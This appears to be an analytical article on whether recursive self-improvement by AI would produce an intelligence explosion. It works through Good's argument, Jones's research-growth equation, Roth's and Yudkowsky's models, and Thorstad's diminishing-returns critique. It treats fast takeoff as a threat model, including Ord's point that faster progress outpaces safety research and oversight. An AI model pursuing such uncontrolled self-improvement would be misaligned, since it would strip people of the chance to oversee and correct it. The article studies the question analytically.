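# Diminishing Returns and Complexity Objections to Recursive Self-Improvement

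## The claim that AI could improve itself explosively

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI progress speed up by itself, so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether the loop would produce an explosion. Some critics grant that AI can help build better AI but don't expect an explosion. They argue that each improvement takes more research effort than the one before (diminishing returns), that the difficulty of hard problems grows faster than machines' ability to solve them, or that something other than intelligence, such as computing power or laboratory time, soon limits progress.

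Everyone in this debate can accept that AI can help improve AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples of this already happening in part: researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, to multiply matrices more efficiently and to help write the code for new AI systems. Ord counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if people still do almost all of the work and the gains quickly fizzle out. The disagreement is about the trajectory of the resulting improvement and the length of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

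### Good's argument

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser attributes the first description of an explosion to the British statistician Irving John Good in 1959. Good (1962) then imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He wrote that at that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science".

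The version that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many authors date to 1965. Good had given talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963, according to a note of his that the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument takes up one paragraph and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
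2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

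Good's argument holds together well up to the claim that the machine could design a better one. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher, explains why. A machine that surpasses people at design can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The objections dispute the next step, from a better machine to an explosion, which Good asserts with the word "unquestionably".

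Even if a machine can design a better one, it remains open whether the successor can do the same, how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, and how long each round takes. According to Ord, Good's paragraph rests on an implicit assumption that the successor can do the same.

Whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the first machine has a capability of 1, the second has 1.5, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but capability goes to 1.75, 1.875 and so on without ever reaching 2. Now suppose every machine is twice as capable as its predecessor, but each round takes twice as long as the last. If the first round takes a year, capability is 2 after one year, 4 after three, 8 after seven and 16 after fifteen. This averages one unit a year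 in every round, so progress doesn't speed up even though capability keeps doubling.

Good's paragraph therefore needs a further premise about the returns to added intelligence. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom each tried to supply one between 2010 and 2014.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date.

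A toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows how hyperbolic growth might arise. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems come to supply all the labour behind the doubling. The next doubling takes two years and makes these digital researchers twice as fast, so the one after it takes only a year, then half a year, then a quarter. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

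The table sets that case beside two tamer ones. All three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
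| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

After one year the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three, so an explosion may be hard to recognise from its early growth. To grow a thousandfold, the linear quantity needs almost two thousand years and the exponential one about twenty. The hyperbolic quantity gets there roughly a day and a half before the end of the fourth year.

Whether exponential growth counts as an explosion depends on how acceleration is measured. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, separates two measures. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each year adds more than the year before, but not in relative terms, because the percentage gain stays the same. It can also be slow, since a thousandfold rise at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years by Thorstad's calculation. Some authors, including Chalmers, model an intelligence explosion as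 exponential, but most have had something faster in mind. If an explosion is defined by shortening doubling times, steady exponential growth is not one.

The infinity in the last row should not be taken literally. Ord uses the term "singular growth" for any curve that would pass every finite level before some fixed date, and he doubts that anyone in the field believes a real system will do this. The formula stops matching reality at some point before that date. Proponents claim that it could match reality for a good while first, perhaps over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

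### How strong the claim is

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concentrates his criticism on that "good while". Following Amnon Eden and colleagues, he divides what he calls the singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. (Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, later described it as the sum of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.) For Thorstad, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. It must keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

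Proponents themselves set this demanding standard. Thorstad quotes two of them, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

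The hardest condition to meet in Thorstad's definition is that the growth be sustained. Many things grow explosively for a time. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, on some economic models faster than exponentially, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Proponents therefore have to show that AI progress will keep accelerating while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude, which a trend line showing acceleration now cannot establish by itself.

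Not everyone who expects an intelligence explosion accepts all of this. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), gives an extreme definition of an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a much weaker version, in which human-level AI leads, through a chain of events, "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They specify no growth law, so a few years of fast progress followed by a plateau would fit their description. An argument that refutes Hutter's singularity may therefore not apply to Muehlhauser and Salamon's explosion.

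Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson base their reply to the critics on this difference. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025) they distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. Both predict a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research, but only the strong version depends on the kind of growth assumption that Thorstad attacks. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, that the arguments for it are considerably stronger, and that the objections to it are weaker. They also defend the strong version, using measurements of progress in machine learning and a growth model. In a talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, Kirk-Giannini conceded that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable but maintained that self-improvement could bring safety-relevant changes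 in a short time.

Even a bounded speed-up could be worrying, as an example from Ord illustrates. A(t) is the capability that AI would reach at time t if only humans did the research. Suppose that self-improvement makes the same history run ten times faster, so that capability follows A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, so a straight line stays straight, but the world gets a decade of human-only progress every year. In the exponential column of the table, the doubling time drops from two years to about two and a half months and stays there. This is not an explosion in the sense defined above, because the doubling time doesn't keep shrinking, but capability still grows a thousandfold in two years.

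Ord's reasons for calling this dangerous mostly concern the speed of progress rather than the level it finally reaches. Faster research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Larger jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. The gap between competitors would also widen. At ten times the speed, a developer six months behind the leader would trail by five years of progress at the old pace, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

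Some objections bear on this weaker claim more than others. Human researchers also run into diminishing returns, so A(t) already reflects them, and ideas getting harder to find does not by itself prevent faster progress along the same path. But for progress to be ten times as fast, research effort and every other input, including chips and experiments, would also have to grow ten times as fast. Bottlenecks are therefore a serious problem for the weak version as well as the strong one.

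### Where the objections begin

Two other kinds of scepticism about AI are easy to confuse with the objections discussed here. Some philosophers deny that machines will reach human-level intelligence soon, or at all; Thorstad cites John Lucas (1964), Hubert Dreyfus (2012), and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022). Others doubt that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion, or that it applies to machines. Thorstad finds both concerns "well taken", but he grants for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense and that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

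A claim about growth needs a number that grows, so some of the difficulty of measuring intelligence remains even if the concept is set aside. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, listed measurement among his counter-arguments in 2016. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he also asked why the human level should be the threshold at which improvement takes off. Recent growth models mostly avoid the measurement problem by instead tracking the software level, which is how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power can do with current algorithms. This is far easier to measure, but Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not strictly of intelligence.

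The growth objections came from several disciplines between 1997 and 2022. In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in his essay "Thinkism" that some questions can be settled only by experiments, which take time. In 2012 the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued from computational complexity that the work some problems require grows so quickly with their size that a much better machine can solve only slightly larger ones. Hutter considered in a paper the same year whether intelligence itself might have a ceiling. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised the problem of bottlenecks, since a process can go no faster than the parts of it that nobody can speed up. Economists including Samuel Kortum in 1997 and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020 documented that ideas get harder to find, and the 2020 study included computer chips among its cases. In 2022 Neil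 Thompson and colleagues added evidence that exponential increases in computing power had produced roughly linear gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

Thorstad assembled much of this into a single case. In a 2022 working paper, he described the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis as "scientifically implausible", but in the 2024 published version he called them "undersupported". The milder word fits his argument better, because he claims that sustained growth of this kind is improbable on its face, not that an explosion is physically impossible. He argues that the people who predict it need strong evidence, which they have not yet produced.

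## When diminishing returns stop an explosion and when they do not

If Thorstad is right that improvements to AI keep getting harder to find, a research workforce of fixed size would make slower and slower progress. But in a self-improvement loop the workforce grows, because better AI amounts to more research labour. The loop speeds up only if that labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. An equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, for an economy of human researchers, makes the comparison exact.

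### Jones's equation

Many economic models of the time treated technological progress as the output of research, and they predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this prediction. He modified one of the models so that long-run growth depends instead on factors such as how fast the population grows. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord's 2026 paper, the central equation is:

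dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is how fast A, the level of technology, is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is. The two exponents describe two ways the returns to research can diminish.

The duplication parameter λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^λ. At λ = 1, progress doubles, but λ is usually lower because large groups are hard to coordinate and several firms may race to patent the same process. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only about half.

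The fishing-out parameter β (beta) concerns what earlier researchers have left behind. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back: the slow fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. Dividing Jones's equation by A shows the effect on the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

At β = 0, a fixed workforce could keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever. At any value above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, which is all that "diminishing returns" means. At β = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes the same workforce about 1.41 (2^0.5) times as long as the one before.

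Technology can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing too. L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 1.2 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology can grow by 1.2 percent a year indefinitely, even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

In this version, population growth comes from outside the model. Over much of history, though, technology helped drive population growth, since better farming fed more people and some of them invented things. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that, over the past million years, growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population size. Kremer modelled this as a feedback loop between people and technology, which produced hyperbolic growth. The years children take to grow up slow this loop, and digital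 researchers would remove that delay.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI systems can do all the work of human researchers. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the software level (AI work per unit of computing power). A now stands for the software level instead of for technology in general:

L = C × A

An algorithmic improvement that halves the computation a digital researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Tom Davidson and colleagues use this step in a 2026 model that Ord takes as his example. Putting C × A in place of L in the growth-rate equation gives:

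growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

The software level now affects its own growth in two opposite ways. Every improvement leaves harder ones behind, which contributes the −β, and every improvement adds labour, which contributes the λ. With computing power fixed, the outcome depends only on which of the two is larger. If λ is larger, r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is larger, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. (Ord gives the letter r to a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at exactly the same point.)

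The threshold for r is 1 because doubling A also doubles labour. Keeping the pace steady while A doubles requires 2^(1/r) times as much labour. At r = 1.2 that is 1.78 times as much, so doubling the labour raises the pace. At r = 0.8 it is 2.38 times as much, so doubling the labour is not enough to maintain the pace.

### The same diminishing returns with opposite outcomes

Two cases with β = 0.5 show how much the second parameter matters. In both, the next doubling of A would take 1.41 times as long as the last if the workforce stayed the same, but the workforce has just doubled.

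With λ = 0.6, doubling the labour makes research 1.52 times as fast. Dividing 1.41 by 1.52 gives 0.93, so each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. These times form a geometric series, so an endless sequence of doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first.

With λ = 0.4, twice the labour makes research only 1.32 times as fast. Each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so the pace halves after ten doublings.

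The table gives the years needed in each case if the first doubling takes one year. The third column adds the case of a human workforce that never grows and faces the same β.

| Doublings of A | Total increase in A | Fixed human workforce | AI labour, λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | AI labour, λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 11 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 10 | about a thousand times | 75 | 7.5 | 14 |
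| 20 | about a million times | about 2,500 | 11 | 42 |
| 40 | about a trillion times | about 2.5 million | 14 | 209 |

On paper, one of the two AI cases passes every finite level before the end of its fifteenth year, while the other slows down for ever. But the time they take to reach the first thousandfold increase differs only by a factor of about two, and the time for the first five doublings differs by less than a year and a half. An observer with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. Ord warns that close to the borderline, small differences in the parameters completely change the eventual behaviour, while real measurements of AI progress are rough.

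Even in the slower case, where r = 0.8, the loop produces a thousandfold improvement in 14 years, whereas a fixed human workforce would need 75 years.

### Two opposite mistakes

On his blog, Reflective Altruism, Thorstad considered a world in which self-improving AI systems eventually do all AI research. He wrote that even then, if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this is wrong because in many coherent models the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of the problem.

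The commenter is right, and the case with λ = 0.6 is one such model. AI does all the research and each doubling is harder than the last, but the pace still rises. The pace falls only if β is greater than λ, and the observation that improvements are getting harder shows just that β is greater than zero.

The commenter also remarked that Thorstad avoids this mistake in the published paper. He argues there that even a small rate of diminishing research productivity, compounded over many cycles of self-improvement, would exert "substantial downward pressure" on growth. He specifies in a footnote that he means the improvement produced by a fixed research input, not how much input AI systems would supply. In Jones's terms, this is a claim about β alone, and nobody who accepts a β above zero needs to dispute it. Thorstad also notes that some models favourable to the singularity hypothesis, such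 as Davidson's (2021) and David Roodman's (2020), already include diminishing research productivity.

Compounding doesn't settle the question in Thorstad's favor, because research speed compounds along with difficulty. At β = 0.5, ten doublings of A make progress 32 times as hard for a given workforce. They also multiply the workforce by 1,024, which makes research 64 times as fast if λ is 0.6 and 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4, so the pace of progress doubles in the first case and halves in the second. Thorstad can fairly ask proponents for evidence that r is above 1 and will stay there, but fishing-out alone doesn't imply a slowdown.

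Positive feedback does not always cause an explosion. In the case with λ = 0.4, AI does all the research and every improvement speeds up work on the next, but progress still slows down. When Good writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he comes close to the converse mistake of assuming that any positive feedback must be explosive.

Magnus Vinding's essay *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 passage in which the technologist Ramez Naam describes corporations as a kind of superintelligence that can improve itself. Naam observes that the percentage growth of Google's revenue, workforce and servers had slowed as the company got larger. Intel and most other large technology firms followed the same pattern. He argues that positive feedback is powerful, but that negative feedback usually comes into play as well. These examples show that the ability to reinvest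 in oneself doesn't guarantee runaway growth, but they are weak evidence about the value of r for AI research, because a company's revenue also depends on the size of its market.

### Roth's toy model

In *Takeoff Speed* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Roth gave an early and careful statement of the sceptical case. He was responding to a story by the blogger Scott Alexander about an AI that starts the year at a rate of forty breakthroughs a year and becomes on average 10 percent faster with each one. By 20 March it makes one a day, and by the night of 29 March one a second. Roth asked what such a story assumes about the returns to research.

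His model has two quantities, the research accumulated so far (R) and the system's intelligence (I). Research accumulates at a rate proportional to intelligence, and intelligence is a function of accumulated research. The outcome depends on that function. In the simplest case, I equals R, so each unit of research always adds the same amount of intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially. In a version with discrete steps, intelligence doubles at each step, and after 1,000 steps its value has more than 300 digits.

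Roth compared this with functions that flatten out as research accumulates. If intelligence is the square root of accumulated research, it grows linearly. If it is the cube root, it grows ever more slowly. If it is the logarithm, it is still below 17 after a million steps. If intelligence is accumulated research raised to any power below 1, it grows only polynomially. Roth concluded that exponential growth requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing marginal returns, which he thought unlikely and contrary to experience.

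Roth's mathematics is correct, and it is a special case of the result above. If I = R^a, his model becomes Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 1/a, so r = a. His dividing line at a power of 1 is therefore the same as the dividing line at r = 1. Roth also noted in a postscript that with any power even slightly above 1, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

The phrase "decreasing marginal returns" causes confusion here. In the linear case, raising intelligence from 100 to 200 requires 100 units of research, and raising it from 200 to 400 requires 200. Each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so β is 1, and returns diminish quite steeply in the sense that matters for doubling times. Growth stays exponential only because the researcher's speed also doubles each time. Roth's case without diminishing returns therefore already includes much of what Thorstad means by diminishing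 returns.

A commenter on the post objected that it is nearly as natural to expect a constant amount of extra effort to double efficiency, and that in practice a clever trick more often improves a system by 10 percent than by a fixed amount. The commenter added that semiconductor output had grown at a faster exponential rate than research investment, which would imply a power above 1. Roth agreed that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply a system's abilities, and called this "a simple point that I hadn't thought about".

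This concession doesn't make Alexander's story realistic, because the story also rests on an extreme assumption, that β is zero. His AI gets a 10 percent gain from every breakthrough, and the hundredth breakthrough takes no more work than the first. Each interval in his timeline lasts about nine-tenths as long as the one before, and all the breakthroughs there could ever be would fit into about 91 days. There is a wide range between Alexander's β of 0 and Roth's boundary at β = 1 where improvements keep getting harder and the loop still accelerates. These figures assume λ = 1, and the range is narrower with more duplication of effort. Neither toy model shows where real AI research falls, so that has to be measured.

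### Assumptions behind the threshold

The neat condition that r be above 1 depends on several simplifications, and some of them favour the sceptics while others favour the proponents.

Full automation is a large assumption. If AI systems work alongside a fixed human staff and the two are interchangeable, doubling A doubles only the AI part of the workforce. Suppose AI supplies a fifth of the labour in the case with r = 1.2. Doubling A then adds 20 percent to total labour and about 12 percent to the speed of research, but the next doubling is 41 percent harder, so progress slows even though r is above 1. With human staff and computing power fixed, the AI share must exceed 1/r, here five-sixths, for progress to accelerate. A lack of acceleration while people still do much of the work is therefore weak evidence that r is below 1. Tasks that AI can't do at all, and for which more AI labour is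 no substitute, would make acceleration harder still.

Holding computing power fixed makes an explosion harder to get in one respect, because it leaves out the new chips that would run more digital researchers. If computing power instead doubles every two years in the case with r = 0.8, the growth rate of A settles at four times that of computing power rather than dwindling towards zero, so A doubles every six months. According to another comment on *Takeoff Speed*, even sharply diminishing returns to research still lead to a singularity in standard growth models where output can pay for more machines, though probably over years rather than weeks. On the other hand, AI research also uses computing power for experiments, and the equation has no separate term for them.

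The step L = C × A also assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doubles the labour. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini's Forum post about *Rebooting the Singularity* disputed this, arguing that each human researcher brings different ideas and training, while every copy of an AI is identical. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining a talented engineer called Ava. A laboratory that hires more engineers draws on a limited pool, so later hires will on average be worse than Ava. Copies of Ava start out with the same ideas, but they can retrain and come up with new ones. He was therefore confident that labour grows roughly one for one with effective computing power, meaning hardware multiplied by software efficiency. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench her blind spots.

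Acceleration can fail if research labour grows slightly less than one for one with effective computing power. If doubling effective computing power multiplies research labour by 2^0.8, or 1.74, acceleration requires 0.8 × r to exceed 1, and a system with r = 1.2 falls just short, at 0.96. Estimates of λ from human research don't settle the question, because human colleagues differ from one another in ways that copies of an AI may not.

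The value of r can also change over time. Suppose λ is 0.6 throughout, but β rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after the first ten doublings because the easier kinds of improvement have run out. The pace doubles over those ten doublings, then falls back to its starting level by the twentieth, when A is about a million times its original level. Progress would look like the start of an explosion for years before fading. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. He still counts a measured value above the threshold as some evidence for singular growth and a value below it as some evidence against.

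The form of the equation is also a choice. Jones's equation uses powers of A, so any faster-than-exponential growth it produces reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this. If A rises at a rate proportional to A × log A, its doubling time keeps shrinking, but A remains finite at every date. Jones's equation also treats improvement as continuous, but each round of improvement takes time, and Ord shows that this delay makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

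The last simplification is that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. A commenter on Roth's post pointed out that a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially will grow linearly if you take its logarithm, and measuring efficiency avoids this problem. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because the digital researchers could, and presumably would, also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency would produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other tasks may level off however much computation is available.

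## Arguments that returns to added intelligence stay high

Good gave no reason to expect each round of self-improvement to be as fruitful as the last. Some proponents later tried to give one. They didn't use Jones's equation, but most of their claims can be restated in terms of it, which helps separate evidence that r is above 1 from arguments that it could be.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers based the case for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In a 2012 reply to commentaries, he restated it as the claim that, within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

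Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, each machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the 73rd machine is over a thousand times as intelligent as its human designers. The thesis has to hold at every step, because intelligence can level off if the gains keep shrinking.

The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes to design. If every generation takes equally long, intelligence grows exponentially, as it does at r = 1. Doubling times shrink only if more intelligent designers also finish sooner, which is a separate assumption.

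Chalmers thought that proportionality was, if anything, too cautious, and that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to a gain well above 10 percent in the next generation. As evidence, he argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the earliest years of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that the example relies on equating intelligence with design skill. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but couldn't have done his work. Restating the thesis in terms of design skill alone doesn't solve the problem, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design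 anything, and his achievement is a reason to think his own design skill was far above average.

These objections seem decisive. The example also has little to do with r. It compares two people who face the same stock of undiscovered ideas, so it can't show how much harder the next idea is to find once somebody has found the easy ones.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a much longer case. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These improve its thinking, which it can then use to obtain further improvements. Yudkowsky called the central quantity, how much the AI's thinking improves each time, "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

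He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction levels off, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi had his team pull out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then settled. The last step brought k to 1.0006, and the level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

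Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

Waiting for a new chip factory would slow an AI's self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to avoid such delays by rewriting its own code or renting existing computers. He points out that an investment that returns 0.1 percent an hour is far better than one that returns a hundredfold in a year, if the gains can be reinvested immediately. Compounded hourly at 0.1 percent, an investment grows more than six thousandfold in a year.

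He sketches three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and improvement gradually stops. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the cycle is short. He says he isn't arguing by analogy with uranium, and such an argument would be flawed because k is not the same thing as r. The reaction in a pile with a constant k above 1 keeps doubling at the same interval. For an AI's doubling time to keep shrinking, k has to rise or the cycle has to get shorter as the system improves.

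### The growth of hominid brains

Yudkowsky expects k to be large mainly because of the evolution of hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives. Natural selection worked on their brains by the same blind method throughout. If improvements in intelligence became steeply harder to find, the later stages should have taken much longer than the early ones. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. He admits that named species are arbitrary markers, but he thinks the wider record of brain sizes, tools and campfires also looks linear or slightly faster.

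He also argues from brain size. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Evolution should settle where a little extra energy adds about as much to an animal's reproductive success whether it goes to the brain or to, say, the immune system. A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking were of little use, the brain should then shrink, just as a household that already has enough light spends less on lighting when it gets more efficient bulbs.

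Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better neural algorithms raised the marginal fitness returns on brain tissue, so that an extra gram of brain added enough to reproductive success to justify the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can make people buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

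He adds a constraint from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and if it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For a 3 percent advantage among 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations. A mutation with a hundredth of that advantage would have a hundredth of the chance and take a hundred times as long. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen that far, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

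This is decent evidence that returns did not collapse on the way from ape to human, and it counts against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in hardware. But growing brains suggest that the curve of returns moved upwards as algorithms improved. With the algorithms held fixed, each extra gram of brain may still have added less than the last.

Fitness is also an imperfect measure of the ability to design minds. Yudkowsky acknowledges that sexual selection may have exaggerated the reward for being slightly cleverer than one's rivals. He also considers whether humans owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to language and large populations, which would make that lead a one-time gain. He doubts that all such gains are in the past, but concedes that raw growth records can hardly settle the question.

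There is a more basic problem with using this record to show that r is above 1. Yudkowsky "folds in" the evolutionary curve by replacing the steady outside pressure of natural selection with an AI whose power to improve itself rises with its intelligence. If steady pressure produced linear progress, the folded-in version grows exponentially. This is Roth's linear case, in which β is 1 and r is no higher than 1. Doubling times would shrink only if the evolutionary curve were faster than linear, and Yudkowsky concedes that growing selection for intelligence could explain all of the apparent acceleration. Even on a favorable reading, then, the hominid record puts r near 1.

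### Chess programs and Moore's law

Yudkowsky lists about a dozen other growth records and warns against choosing a favourite, because they don't all follow the same law. Chess alone provides evidence for both sides. If a program stays the same, exponentially more computing power lets it search only linearly deeper, and its Elo rating also rises about linearly. But the programs also improved. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion, about a fifth of the computing power. On the Elo scale, that gap gives Deep Rybka 3 an expected score of roughly 95 percent against Deep Blue, if the two ratings are comparable.

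Better software can do a great deal with existing hardware, which a fast self-improvement loop would need. But the comparison doesn't include how much work went into the software, so it doesn't give a value for r.

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is more informative. Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued the same steady trend after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky argued that chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should improve them faster. He went further and claimed that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevents an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could make only slower-than-exponential progress.

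That claim is wrong if the number of engineers is growing. At r = 0.8, a steadily growing workforce still makes exponential progress, but progress by AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power slows down. Exponential progress in the past therefore doesn't rule out a fizzle. The useful comparison is between the growth of progress and of effort.

Yudkowsky also reports that at Intel, as in the comment on Roth's post, computing power grew faster than research investment, which puts r above 1. Figures that Thorstad cites for a different purpose allow a rough estimate of r. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5 for chips.

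Science as a whole looks much less encouraging. Yudkowsky thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He mostly blames bureaucracy and the way people organise research, and expects AI to do better. It might, but he offers this as a guess about a field that isn't his. Someone who took this record at face value would conclude that r is low.

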